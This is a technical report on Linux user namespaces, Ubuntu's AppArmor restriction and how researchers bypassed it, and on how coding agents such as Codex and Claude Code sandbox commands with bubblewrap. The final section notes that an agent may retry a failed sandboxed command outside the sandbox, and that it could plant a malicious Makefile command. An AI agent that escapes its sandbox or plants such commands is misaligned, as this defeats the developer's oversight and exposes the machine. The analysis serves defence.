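Torvalds said distributions were turning user namespaces off, while Biederman said every "old-school distro" he knew of had them on by default. Biederman was closer to the truth about defaults, since Debian had turned them on the year before, but many distributions kept a switch for turning them off. In May 2024 Biederman conceded that user namespaces "undoubtedly" enlarge the attack surface for unprivileged users, but he believed distributions had stopped carrying their own patches long ago. Johansen (2024), in *[PATCH 1/3]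 capabilities*, replied that almost all of them still had the extra switch and left user namespaces enabled.

### What an administrator can turn off

The existing controls differ in whom they affect. The last row of the table describes proposals from 2024.

| Control | What it blocks | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone=0` (Debian and Arch) | New user namespaces for ordinary users | bubblewrap, Flatpak and rootless containers |
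| `user.max_user_namespaces=0` | New user namespaces for everyone, including root | All of the above, containers that root starts in a user namespace, and some system services |
| `user.max_net_namespaces=0` | New network namespaces for everyone, including root | Containers and sandboxes that need their own network |
| Rules in a security module | New user namespaces, or powers inside them, for chosen programs | Programs that need a user namespace but have no rule allowing it |
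| Limit on capabilities inside user namespaces (proposed) | Some or all root powers inside a namespace | Programs that need those powers, for instance to set up a container's network |

Debian's switch is less disruptive than the limit Debian recommends. In *sysctl knobs for user namespaces*, the Arch user rabidporpoise (2026) found that UPower, a battery-monitoring service, ran normally on Arch's hardened kernel, which lets only privileged processes create user namespaces. It failed to start once `max_user_namespaces` was zero. On a Kubernetes machine, setting the limit to zero would also prevent pods from having their own user namespaces, which help defend against container escapes.

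Blocking network namespaces is narrower in one respect, because sandboxes that only change a program's view of the file system still work. A process that can't create a network namespace stays in the host's, where being root in its own user namespace gives it no control over the network. In Edera's catalogue, 22 of the 42 flaws were in netfilter or other networking code, and this setting would have blocked most of those 22 if the attacker had no other network namespace to use. It would not have stopped a file system flaw such as CVE-2022-0185. It would also break ordinary containers, even those that don't use user namespaces, because Docker normally gives each container its own network namespace.

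Unlike the numerical limits, security modules can restrict some programs and not others. The hook in Linux 6.1 supports rules in SELinux and in BPF programs, and Ubuntu uses AppArmor to withhold capabilities inside the namespace from programs without a suitable profile. But someone has to write and maintain a rule for each legitimate program.

Ubuntu's approach prompted a simpler proposal from Solar Designer (2024), the founder of the Openwall project. In *Linux*, he suggested a setting for how deeply nested a user namespace can be before its capabilities stop working. With a limit of one, a container could still configure its network, but root in a sandbox or container nested inside it could not configure its own. Services that systemd starts without network access would probably keep working too, because they use a network namespace only to cut themselves off from the network. However,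 an ordinary user of the host could still create a first-level namespace and attack the kernel from there. Solar Designer accepted this, reasoning that administrators who run containers with their own networks probably worry more about the people inside them than about users on the host. The following month, Jonathan Calmels proposed kernel patches that would also have limited capabilities inside user namespaces. Biederman made his concession about the attack surface in reply to these patches.

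### Current defaults outside Ubuntu

| Distribution | Can ordinary users create user namespaces by default? | Earlier default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debian | Yes | No, up to Debian 10 |
| RHEL | Yes | No, up to RHEL 7 |
| Fedora | Yes | Not established |
| SUSE | Probably | Not established |
| Arch, standard kernel | Yes | No, in 2016 |
| Arch, hardened kernel | No | Not established |

The entries for Debian, RHEL and Fedora are consistent with the pedit COW and OVSwrap exploits. Both exploits need an unprivileged user namespace, and at least one of them worked on each of these distributions. The evidence for SUSE is weaker, consisting of a general remark by Biederman from 2022 and a similar one in bubblewrap's release notes.

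None of these distributions appears to have changed its default in 2026, despite the run of kernel flaws. Bubblewrap 0.12 removed setuid mode, which put pressure on the few systems that still block unprivileged user namespaces. Users of Arch's hardened kernel could previously keep their sandboxes by installing the setuid package. They now have to allow unprivileged user namespaces, stay on an old version of bubblewrap, or give up the programs that depend on bubblewrap.

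## How does Ubuntu's restriction work, and has it held?

Ubuntu tries to let sandboxes use user namespaces while stopping attackers from using them to reach the kernel. Since version 24.04, any program may create a user namespace, but only programs on an approved list get capabilities inside it. This has blocked real exploits. But researchers who could run ordinary commands on an Ubuntu machine have bypassed it several times, and some attacks did not need a user namespace.

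### A list of programs instead of a switch

Canonical announced the restriction in 2023, for Ubuntu 23.10. The company argued that because an exploit generally targets one application, AppArmor could allow or deny unprivileged user namespaces for each program instead of disabling them for the whole machine. The announcement cited a Google report in which 44% of exploits had needed an unprivileged user namespace, so even a perfect restriction would not have stopped the other 56%.

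In the original design, the kernel refused to create a user namespace for an ordinary program unless the program's AppArmor profile contained the rule `userns`. Ubuntu 23.10 shipped with this restriction off, but administrators could turn it on to try it. In April 2024, Ubuntu 24.04 turned on a softer version by default. Qualys' *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions* quotes Alex Murray of Canonical, who explained that every application could now create a user namespace but would get no additional permissions inside it. Murray expected more programs to cope with this than with an outright refusal.

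### What happens to a program without approval

A program without an AppArmor profile runs under a default one called "unconfined", which restricts almost nothing. *The Journey of Bypassing Ubuntu's Unprivileged Namespace Restriction* (Pumpkin, 2025) traces, through Ubuntu's kernel source, what happens when such a program tries to create a user namespace. The kernel moves the process to a different profile, `unprivileged_userns`, which allows the namespace but denies the process every capability and forbids it to change profile again.

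Fred, the user from the earlier example, would notice this as soon as he typed `unshare -rU`. The kernel creates the namespace, but `unshare` then has to write its own user ID map, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the namespace, and AppArmor denies it. Qualys got one step further with a different tool, apparently because that tool's parent process writes the map and had not moved to the restrictive profile. The new shell reported UID 0 but lacked root's privileges, so its first attempt to mount something failed. A request for a firewall table would fail in the same way, before the packet filter had read any of it.

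Approved programs keep their capabilities. Ubuntu's developers thought it was not feasible to write a complete AppArmor profile for each of them, so most got a very short profile that restricts nothing and adds the `userns` rule. Google Chrome's profile, for example, is essentially a name, a path and that rule.

Much of this restriction exists only in Ubuntu's kernel. Johansen (2024) explained in *Restricted userns* that the main Linux kernel gained the `userns` rule for individual profiles in version 6.7, but not the part that restricts unconfined programs. Ubuntu's patches hard-coded that part, but it had to be moved into AppArmor's configurable policy before it could go into the main kernel. Johansen hoped to finish that work for Linux 6.14.

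The shortcut caused a failure in a test version of Ubuntu's live session, which runs Ubuntu without installing it, in September 2025, according to *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* (2025), a report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker. The kernel could not find the `unprivileged_userns` profile there, so it blocked all new user namespaces. The image library glycin then couldn't start bwrap, and the desktop wallpaper didn't load. The developers fixed this by turning the restriction off in the live session.

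### The two settings

Two kernel settings control the restriction. `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` turns on the behaviour described above, and `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_unconfined` stops an unconfined program from switching to a more permissive profile. If only the first is on, fred can ask AppArmor to run his shell under Chrome's profile, which gives the shell Chrome's permission to use capabilities in a user namespace.

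Canonical knew this from the start. Its 2023 instructions for trying the feature included turning on both settings, and Qualys found that Ubuntu's security podcast had explained the reason in October 2023. But Ubuntu 24.04 turned on only the namespace setting. According to Pumpkin, the profile-switching setting has been on by default since Ubuntu 25.04.

### Finding the programs that needed approval

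Before releasing Ubuntu 23.10, Canonical's developers searched the whole package archive for programs that request user namespaces, then checked which did so as an ordinary user. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* lists the results. Podman, Buildah, crun, runc, Flatpak, LXC and the mail program Thunderbird all needed profiles. The sandboxing tool Firejail didn't need one because it is setuid root, a design that user namespaces were meant to make unnecessary.

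Garcia opened the corresponding report for 24.04, *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*. In December 2023 the developers added profiles for popular software from outside the archive, including Firefox, Signal, Slack, Discord, Steam and Visual Studio Code.

Canonical's list of programs that use user namespaces was still incomplete when Martin Pitt tested the administration tool Cockpit on the coming release and found that its desktop mode had stopped working. Cockpit uses a user namespace to isolate its web server and a browser, and Pitt considered that isolation crucial for security. A short permissive profile fixed the problem, but Pitt asked whether it would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Johansen replied that the failure was intended and the profile was welcome, because Canonical was still compiling the list.

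A profile identifies a program by its path, so a program installed in an unexpected place isn't approved. Profiles can't safely cover paths in home directories, because a user could save an exploit there under the approved name. So a program downloaded into a home directory can't use capabilities in a user namespace until someone with root privileges either runs it with `sudo` or writes a profile for it, as a developer explains in Launchpad's *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*.

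### Why bwrap got no profile at first

bwrap was harder to deal with, because its whole purpose is to start other programs. With a permissive profile for bwrap, an attacker could have started an exploit through it and kept every capability in the new namespace. Ubuntu Desktop installs bwrap by default, so this would have worked on almost any desktop. Canonical decided against a profile for bwrap, and against one for `unshare` for the same reason.

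The decision broke software that used bubblewrap for protection. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported in June that GNOME Web could not create web apps on 24.04 and that Wike, a Wikipedia reader, had the same problem. One participant in the Launchpad discussion called bubblewrap's failure a significant regression and pointed out that people were proposing updates to get programs working again by dropping bubblewrap's sandbox.

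Administrators could also restore bwrap themselves. *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024), published the day before the release, includes a permissive profile for it. The profile works, but it gives every user of the machine the bypass that Canonical was trying to avoid.

Canonical's developers were meanwhile working on a better solution, a profile that gives bwrap capabilities so it can mount directories and set up the sandbox's network, but denies capabilities to the programs it starts. An attacker can still make bwrap perform the operations it offers, but can't use bwrap's capabilities to send the kernel arbitrary requests. A second sandbox inside the first gets no capabilities either.

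The forum thread *Apparmor Breaks Flatpak and Firejail* shows the new arrangement in a test version of Ubuntu 25.04, where it seems to have caused problems at first. A Flatpak app ran under two profiles at once, one for bwrap and one called `unpriv_bwrap`. AppArmor lets such a process do only what both profiles allow.

### Borrowing someone else's approval

On 15 January 2025, the security company Qualys reported three ways to bypass the restriction to Canonical. In each, the attacker runs a program under one of the permissive profiles that Ubuntu supplies, and can then create a user namespace with full capabilities without attacking the kernel's check.

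The easiest bypass uses a standard AppArmor tool that starts a program under any profile the user names. Another uses BusyBox, a small program that contains a shell and is present on both Ubuntu servers and desktops. BusyBox had a permissive profile, so anything started from its shell could use capabilities in a user namespace. On a desktop, Qualys also made the file manager Nautilus load a library that Qualys supplied, which then ran under Nautilus's profile.

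The profile-switching setting stops only the easiest bypass. Qualys developed the BusyBox and Nautilus bypasses on the assumption that Ubuntu would turn that setting on.

Ubuntu's decisions on BusyBox and bwrap seem inconsistent. Both programs come with Ubuntu Desktop and can start any other program, but only BusyBox got a permissive profile. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that BusyBox's profile was broad because Canonical couldn't predict how people would use the program. Canonical couldn't predict how people would use bwrap either.

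Other people found the same weakness independently. In February 2025, Pumpkin, a researcher at the security company DEVCORE, saw a claim on Twitter that the restriction was easy to bypass, and found a bypass within a few hours of reading the code. The kernel applies its strict rule only to processes under the default unconfined profile. Pumpkin's program avoided the rule by requesting a different unrestrictive profile directly from the kernel, without using the AppArmor tool.

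Pumpkin had meant to combine this with a flaw in the kernel's network code at that year's Pwn2Own contest. A week later the organisers replaced Ubuntu with Red Hat Enterprise Linux as the Linux target. Red Hat doesn't restrict user namespaces, so the bypass was useless there. After about a month of discussion, Canonical concluded that the bypass was a variant of Qualys's findings and worked only with the profile-switching setting off. DEVCORE published it in June.

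Another researcher had also published the BusyBox route on 21 March, six days before Qualys's report. So at least three parties had found ways around the restriction within about three months, one of them in roughly an afternoon. Attackers could presumably have done the same.

### Canonical's reply

Canonical described these findings as limitations of a hardening measure, "not security vulnerabilities". The attacker becomes root only inside a namespace and gains no new power over the host. Most other distributions let every user do this by default, as Qualys notes in its own report. The attacker still needs a kernel flaw to take over the machine.

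This is a fair description of what a bypass achieves by itself, but an administrator who relied on the restriction to keep a flaw in nf_tables unreachable until it was fixed has less reason to be reassured. On a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04, an attacker with a shell could reach nf_tables after one extra step.

Canonical advised administrators to turn on the profile-switching setting and to disable the BusyBox and Nautilus profiles if they didn't need them. Without its profile, Nautilus can't make thumbnails unless the administrator also installs the purpose-built profile for bwrap. Canonical warned that any other installed program with a permissive profile can be used to bypass the restriction in a similar way. It also promised to make the fixes standard in later releases.

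Ubuntu 25.04 then turned on the profile-switching setting. *Ubuntu’s userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall* (trackr.live) reports that the same release removed the BusyBox and Nautilus profiles and added the tighter bwrap profile, but advises readers to check which profiles their own machines have.

### CrackArmor

In March 2026, Qualys showed that an ordinary user could write a new approval instead of borrowing one. Qualys' *CrackArmor* describes nine flaws in AppArmor's kernel code. The most important flaw involved the special files that administrators use to load and remove profiles. Any user could open these files, and AppArmor checked only whether the program writing to them had the necessary privileges, so an attacker could open one and trick a privileged program into writing to it.

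Qualys used this to load a permissive profile for an ordinary command on Ubuntu 24.04.3 and got full capabilities in a user namespace, even with the profile-switching setting on. An attacker could also remove the profiles that protect system services. Because a profile denies whatever it doesn't allow, an attacker could also lock everyone out of a server by loading an empty profile for its remote login service.

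CrackArmor could also give an attacker root on the host, which the 2025 bypasses could not do without a separate kernel flaw. In one attack, Qualys loaded a profile that prevented `sudo` from giving up its root privileges. On a machine with the Postfix mail server, `sudo` then ran the attacker's commands as root. Ubuntu no longer installs Postfix by default, so Qualys then looked for mistakes in the kernel code that reads profiles. One mistake, in which the kernel used memory it had already freed, let an ordinary user become root on Ubuntu 24.04.3 and Debian 13.1.

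This time Canonical treated the findings as vulnerabilities. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*, the kernel flaws received eleven CVE numbers, one for each patch. Canonical issued updates for the kernel and for `sudo`, and hardened `su`, the privileged program that Qualys had used to write to AppArmor's files. `su` requires a password, so an attacker who had broken into a service account that had no password couldn't use this method.

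A malicious container image, however, might exploit the kernel flaws without help from a privileged program, and could in theory escape to the host, although nobody had demonstrated this when Canonical published its advice. The kernel update was the only remedy for machines that run such images.

CrackArmor shows that the kernel code enforcing a restriction can fail through bugs, just like the network and file system code the restriction is supposed to keep out of reach. But Ubuntu's user namespace restriction did not cause the exposure to CrackArmor. AppArmor was already part of Ubuntu, and the flaw in its profile files affects releases back to 14.04, which came out nine years before the restriction. Debian has no such restriction and was also exposed, because it too turns AppArmor on by default.

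### Dirty Frag as a test

Dirty Frag, a real exploit, tested the restriction in May 2026. Only its IPsec flaw needed a user namespace. InfoQ quotes Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, as saying that this flaw can't be triggered where Ubuntu's AppArmor policy blocks the namespace.

The other flaw was in RxRPC, a network protocol used mainly by the Andrew File System. Most distributions don't include the RxRPC module, but Ubuntu loads it by default. Kim combined the two flaws because the IPsec flaw worked on distributions that allow unprivileged user namespaces, and the RxRPC flaw worked on Ubuntu.

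The restriction worked as intended, but an ordinary user could still get root on Ubuntu because of an uncommon protocol that few Ubuntu users need. Not loading that protocol's module would have protected Ubuntu against the published exploit as much as the restriction did, but neither measure would have been enough alone.

Older Ubuntu releases were exposed through the IPsec flaw, which dates from 2017, because Canonical never extended the namespace restriction to releases before 23.10. The RxRPC flaw dates only from June 2023, so the original kernel of Ubuntu 22.04 presumably didn't have it.

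In *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026), Canonical told administrators who couldn't update at once to block the modules for both protocols, since blocking one would leave the other flaw open. This broke IPsec VPNs and the Andrew File System. Canonical did not suggest relying on the user namespace restriction to protect against the IPsec flaw. That would have been risky on Ubuntu 24.04, because an attacker could have first switched to an AppArmor profile that allows user namespaces.

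The restriction did better against the pedit COW exploit, which had no second route and failed on Ubuntu 26.04.

### Ubuntu 26.04, LXD and Incus

Ubuntu's April 2026 overview of security changes in version 26.04 doesn't mention the restriction. But users who upgrade only between long-term releases will get the changes from 25.04 in this version, most importantly the profile-switching setting. The overview does mention a still-experimental AppArmor feature that prompts the user before an application opens files or devices.

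The desktop has also become more dependent on bwrap, through the image loader glycin. According to Ubuntu's release notes, gdk-pixbuf, an image library that around 700 packages rely on, now passes images to glycin. A broken bwrap stopped particular applications in 2024, but in Ubuntu 26.04 it could stop images from loading in much of the desktop. Canonical therefore can no longer easily leave bwrap without a working profile.

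The profile-switching setting caused trouble for Incus, a container manager derived from LXD. In the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a user who had just upgraded an Incus host reported that software updates hung inside its unprivileged containers. AppArmor was stopping processes in the same container from signalling each other, so parent processes couldn't end their children, and eventually the server ran out of memory. The user traced this to AppArmor adding another profile to the containers' processes, which meant the rule allowing those signals no longer matched, and fixed it by turning the setting off.

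On 29 April 2026 Stéphane Graber changed Zabbly's Incus packages so that they turn off Ubuntu's restriction automatically. A user complained that the official solution was "to just turn off security". Someone defended the change in a reply, saying that only Ubuntu turns the restriction on by default and that it breaks nearly every container manager that relies on user namespaces and AppArmor's own namespaces. LXD, which Canonical develops, also resets the setting.

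LXD may go further. According to Canonical's 2025 advice, it completely disables the user namespace restriction while running, which makes the profile-switching setting irrelevant. Both settings apply to the whole machine, so a container manager that changes them also removes protection from users and services unrelated to containers.

| System | Namespace setting | Profile-switching setting | What an ordinary user with a shell can do |
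| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ubuntu 23.10 as released | Off | Off | Get full capabilities in a user namespace directly |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | On | Off | Switch to a permissive profile first |
| Ubuntu 25.04 to 26.04 | On | On | Run code through an installed program that has a permissive profile |
| Ubuntu 26.04 with Zabbly's Incus | On | Off | Switch to a permissive profile first |
| Ubuntu with LXD running | Off, according to Canonical | Irrelevant | Get full capabilities in a user namespace directly |

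The table assumes that the administrator has installed the fixes for CrackArmor and hasn't changed the settings by hand.

### Which attackers it stops

The restriction on Ubuntu 24.04 is little more than an inconvenience to an attacker who can already run any command. It stops a public exploit written for Debian or Fedora if the attacker runs it unchanged, but anyone who has read Qualys's report can adapt the exploit.

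On Ubuntu 26.04, how well the restriction works depends on what other software is installed. A developer's desktop may well have Chrome, Visual Studio Code and Podman, all with permissive profiles. According to Canonical, Qualys's method of loading a library into Nautilus works with any program that has such a profile. A small server has far fewer of these programs, so an attacker there might find no way to use another program's permission to create user namespaces. The restriction is therefore considerably more useful on a server, provided that nobody has installed LXD or Incus.

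The restriction works better against an attacker who has broken into a program that AppArmor properly confines. If a flaw in the printing service lets an attacker run code inside it, that code runs under the service's own profile, which limits the programs it can start and does not normally let it switch to another profile. Unless that profile has a `userns` rule, the code can't get capabilities in a user namespace. Canonical makes the same argument for programs with flaws that don't give the attacker a general-purpose shell. This part of the protection doesn't depend entirely on Ubuntu's patches, so another distribution that uses AppArmor could write profiles to take advantage of it.

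Browsers, mail programs and chat applications are among the programs that Canonical had to exempt from this protection, because their own sandboxes use user namespaces. These programs also regularly open hostile content. An attacker who takes over the main process of Firefox or Thunderbird inherits its permission to use capabilities inside a user namespace. A browser normally handles web pages in separate, more tightly sandboxed processes, so the attacker would have to break out of one of those first.

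Administrators can reduce the number of exemptions. AppArmor's status command lists the permissive profiles and the processes using them. Most of these profiles are harmless because they belong to programs that aren't installed. Removing an installed program that nobody uses stops attackers from using its exemption. Disabling the profile of a program that people need only occasionally has the same effect, but the program's sandbox may then stop working.

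## How do coding agents' sandboxes depend on user namespaces?

A coding agent uses a language model to edit code and run shell commands on a developer's machine. Often nobody reads these commands before they run, and they may run code from packages the agent has just downloaded. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed can each run commands in a Linux sandbox that relies on unprivileged user namespaces. On a system that restricts these namespaces, Cursor goes back to asking the developer before it runs a command, while Zed may run the command without a sandbox.

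Users can get the sandbox working by changing system settings. But one of the changes recommended for Ubuntu lets every user of the machine, as well as the code inside the sandbox, get around Ubuntu's restriction on unprivileged user namespaces.

### How four agents build their sandboxes

The table follows the makers' own accounts: Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* for Codex, Cursor's *Terminal* and Zed's *Sandboxing*. Cursor and Zed are code editors with built-in agents.

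| Agent | File access | Network access | Unix sockets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | bubblewrap | Only through a proxy, to approved domains | Blocked if the user installs an optional seccomp filter |
| Codex | bubblewrap, or Landlock if the user selects it | Off by default, or through a proxy | Blocked by seccomp when the proxy is in use |
| Cursor | Landlock, or bubblewrap as a fallback | Blocked, or limited to approved domains | Not documented |
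| Zed | bubblewrap | Blocked until the user approves it | Blocked |

Codex and Cursor sandbox commands by default. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on.

Codex's history shows why user namespaces are hard to avoid. Until March 2026, its default sandbox used seccomp and Landlock, the kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own file access. Neither requires a user namespace. But a Landlock rule that makes a project writable also makes everything inside it writable, so it is awkward to protect the project's `.git` directory. The old sandbox therefore tried to create a user namespace so it could mount such directories read-only. For machines that blocked the namespace, OpenAI changed the sandbox to skip those mounts and apply Landlock alone.

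In February 2026 OpenAI added bubblewrap as an option because it offered finer control over the network and a more uniform way to make some directories writable and others read-only. OpenAI made it the default on 11 March.

Cursor combines Landlock with a user namespace in which the command runs as UID 0, presumably because Landlock alone can't cut a command off from the network. Scripts can therefore get the wrong user ID. For example, one that starts a Docker container under the current user's ID would start it as root, so Cursor supplies the developer's real ID in a separate variable.

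### One command in Codex

Suppose that a developer with UID 1000 asks Codex to test a project in `/home/dev/shop`, and the model responds with the command `npm test`. With Codex's default settings, the command runs as follows:

1. Codex checks its approval policy. In the default `workspace-write` mode, a routine command can run in the sandbox without the developer's approval.
2. Codex starts a helper program, which looks for `bwrap`. It takes the first copy on the developer's search path that isn't in the current directory, presumably so that a malicious project can't supply its own.
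3. The helper runs `bwrap` with the options `--unshare-user`, `--unshare-pid` and `--unshare-net`. These request new user, PID and network namespaces, and `bwrap` always creates a mount namespace as well.
4. The new user namespace owns the other three, so `bwrap` has the capabilities to set them up. It makes the whole host file system visible but read-only, then attaches `/home/dev/shop` as writable, and finally makes the `.git` and `.codex` directories inside it read-only again. It also mounts a new `/proc` that shows only the sandbox's processes.
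5. `bwrap` gives up its capabilities and starts the helper again, this time inside the sandbox. The helper sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops setuid programs from giving the command extra powers, and applies a seccomp filter to network calls.
6. The helper runs `npm test`. Every process that the tests start inherits the same limits.

The tests can read almost any file the developer can, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the developer has configured Codex to hide them. They can change the project's files but not its Git metadata, so they can't plant a hook that Git would later run outside the sandbox. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the new network namespace has no outside connection, so the tests can't contact other machines.

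A process that escapes through a flaw in `bwrap` has the developer's access to the machine, as it would after escaping from a rootless container.

### Letting some traffic out

Many commands need the network, for instance to install a package. Claude Code gives them access through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. According to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a review of the package that Anthropic uses for its sandbox, commands reach the proxy through Unix (AF_UNIX) sockets. The proxy checks the name of the requested host against a list of approved domains, which starts empty. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host.

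A sandboxed command may also be able to connect to a service on the host through a Unix socket, because a network namespace doesn't isolate sockets that have a path in the file system. Docker's control socket is the worst case, because anyone who can use it can start a container with access to the host's files. Anthropic warns users not to allow access to that socket.

Claude Code, however, needs a seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, and the user may have to install it separately. Without the filter, sandboxed commands may be able to use Docker if the developer can use it without a password. Codex needs Unix sockets to set up its own proxy connection, so it blocks new Unix sockets only after that connection is working.

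The sandbox also covers only part of the agent. Claude Code's file-editing tools, its hooks (commands it runs automatically at certain points) and the local tool servers it starts all run outside the sandbox. Zed warns that an agent can put a malicious command in a project's `Makefile`, and that the command will run with the developer's full access the next time they run `make` in an ordinary terminal. This attack doesn't require a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox.

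### What happens on Ubuntu 24.04

Without a suitable AppArmor profile on Ubuntu 24.04, `bwrap` fails at the first step that needs a capability. OpenAI recorded two errors from affected Codex users: permission denied while setting up the user ID map, and a failure to configure the loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to reach each other. Both errors occur before the agent's command starts, so what happens next depends on how the agent responds.

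| Agent | If the sandbox can't start |
| --- | --- |
| Codex | Warns at startup, and sandboxed commands fail |
| Claude Code, `bwrap` not installed | Runs commands without a sandbox |
| Claude Code, `bwrap` installed but failing | The command fails, and Claude may retry it outside the sandbox |
| Cursor | Asks for approval before running commands |
| Zed | May run the command without a sandbox and add a warning to its output |

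Codex originally detected the problem only when a command failed. In April 2026 OpenAI added a startup test that runs bubblewrap (`bwrap`) with new user and network namespaces and checks for the known errors. The user has to switch Codex to Landlock manually, and Landlock can't enforce some of the more detailed file rules. On the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which has no user namespaces, Codex refuses sandboxed commands that need bubblewrap.

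If `bwrap` is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. It shows a warning first, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit instead.

If `bwrap` is installed but can't finish setting up, the sandboxed command fails. Claude may then try to run it again outside the sandbox. The developer normally gets a permission prompt first, but not in the mode that bypasses permission checks or when an existing rule allows the command. An organisation that requires the sandbox therefore also needs to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which disables the retry.

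Dang_Tran found in *Sandbox option is missing in Auto-run mode on Ubuntu* that Cursor hides its sandbox option if a test at startup fails. The developer must then either approve commands or let everything run without a sandbox. Approval is safe only if the developer reads each request, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the tedium of repeated approvals as a reason for sandboxing.

Zed's fallback is the riskiest of the four because its warning comes with the command's output. By the time the developer reads it, the command may already have run with full access.

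### Inside a container

If a developer runs the whole agent in a container, `bwrap` has to create a nested user namespace. Codex had a problem with this setup in early March 2026. Its helper explicitly requested mount, PID and network namespaces but relied on `bwrap`'s default for the user namespace. By default, `bwrap` creates one for an ordinary user but not for UID 0, since root normally has enough privileges to create the other namespaces directly.

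Container runtimes often withhold CAP_SYS_ADMIN from root in the container. The kernel therefore refused to create the namespaces, and `bwrap` stopped with "Operation not permitted". OpenAI fixed this on 5 March by always passing `--unshare-user`, which gives the process a full set of capabilities in a new user namespace and so allows it to create the other namespaces.

The fix works only if the container may create a user namespace. Docker's default seccomp filter forbids this, and so do hosts that block unprivileged user namespaces. Alazhari describes the resulting failure in *Fix bwrap Error on Ubuntu 24.04 in Docker for Codex CLI*, where `bwrap` failed with a permission error when creating a namespace and Codex could no longer apply its edits to files. The fix suits containers with a looser seccomp filter or none, as in some Kubernetes pods.

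Mounting `/proc` can also fail inside a container, because container runtimes mask parts of it and the kernel blocks a process in a user namespace from mounting a fresh copy that would reveal them. Codex then retries without a new `/proc`. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes `bwrap` reuse the container's `/proc`, which lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes in the container. Anthropic says this considerably weakens the sandbox and recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation.

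The simplest alternative is to use the container as the sandbox. Older Codex documentation from OpenAI recommends this where the agent's own sandbox doesn't work. The developer configures the container to provide the isolation, then runs Codex in it with `danger-full-access`, which turns off the inner sandbox. Docker's filter can then stay on, and no one needs to allow nested user namespaces. But the agent and its commands then share files, network access, and any passwords or keys the agent uses. The developer also has to set network rules for the whole container, because there is no inner sandbox to apply stricter ones to each command.

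### Remedies on Ubuntu

For an agent that runs directly on Ubuntu, the makers suggest different repairs.

| Remedy | Who offers it | Who can use capabilities in a user namespace afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off the restriction | OpenAI, as a last resort | Every program |
| General profile for `bwrap` | Anthropic | `bwrap` and any program it starts |
| `bwrap-userns-restrict` profile | OpenAI and Zed | `bwrap`, but not the programs it starts |
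| Profile for the agent's own helper | Cursor | The helper, within the limits of its profile |
| Landlock instead of bubblewrap | OpenAI, as an older option | Nobody new |

Setting `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns=0` always works, but it turns off the restriction for the whole machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells users of Ubuntu 24.04 to install the `bwrap-userns-restrict` profile first and to change the setting only if that fails. Another copy of OpenAI's documentation gives the setting as the only remedy, so some users have probably turned off the restriction when the profile would have been enough.

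Canonical's own solution is the `bwrap-userns-restrict` profile, which Ubuntu 24.04 users can get from an extra package and Ubuntu 25.04 and later install by default. The profile applies only to `/usr/bin/bwrap`. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex 0.115.0 used a copy of `bwrap` built into its own program, so it failed on machines where the system's copy worked. Six days after making bubblewrap the default, OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy.

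Cursor's approach grants no permission to `bwrap`, but its profiles have had problems. In *Agent CLI*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a company employee confirmed that the profile for its command-line agent shipped with the `userns` rule disabled, to stay compatible with older versions of AppArmor. On newer versions, a program with its own profile can't create a user namespace without that rule, so the profile meant to make the sandbox work stopped it from starting. The user who reported this was on a shared computing cluster and couldn't edit the profile without an administrator.

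The same profile covers a file inside the user's home directory, so once an administrator adds the missing rule, malware saved at that path could use the permission too. The capabilities the profile allows would determine how much the malware gains. A profile described in *Terminal Sandbox Issue Linux*, another thread on Cursor's forum, also covers home directories, for remote sessions. The Chromium project suggests a similar profile for developers who build the browser themselves, but calls it only "slightly safer" than turning the restriction off.

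Landlock requires none of these system changes, but with it Codex loses finer file rules, such as a read-only directory within a writable one. Setuid `bwrap` is no longer an alternative, and Zed won't run it.

### What a general bwrap profile gives away

In its May documentation, Anthropic tells Ubuntu users to install an AppArmor profile that marks `/usr/bin/bwrap` as unconfined and adds the `userns` rule. Canonical decided against this kind of profile.

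As in Qualys's BusyBox bypass, a program that `bwrap` starts stays under `bwrap`'s profile unless it has one of its own. Anthropic's statement that the profile applies only to `bwrap`, and not to the commands it runs, is therefore wrong for programs without their own profile.

Suppose an administrator installs the profile on a shared machine so that one developer can use Claude Code. Fred, the ordinary user from earlier sections, has an account there and a kernel exploit that needs nf_tables:

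1. Fred tells `bwrap` to start the exploit with the whole host file system visible. Any user may do this.
2. The profile lets `bwrap` create a user namespace and use capabilities inside it.
3. `bwrap` gives up those capabilities and starts the exploit, which remains under `bwrap`'s profile.
4. The exploit creates a nested user namespace. The profile contains the `userns` rule, so AppArmor lets it use the full set of capabilities there.
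5. The exploit creates a network namespace and sends its request to nf_tables.

Fred never needs Claude Code. The profile-switching setting that Ubuntu turned on in version 25.04 doesn't stop the exploit either, because the exploit doesn't switch profiles. Ubuntu's restriction no longer prevents Fred from reaching the kernel flaw.

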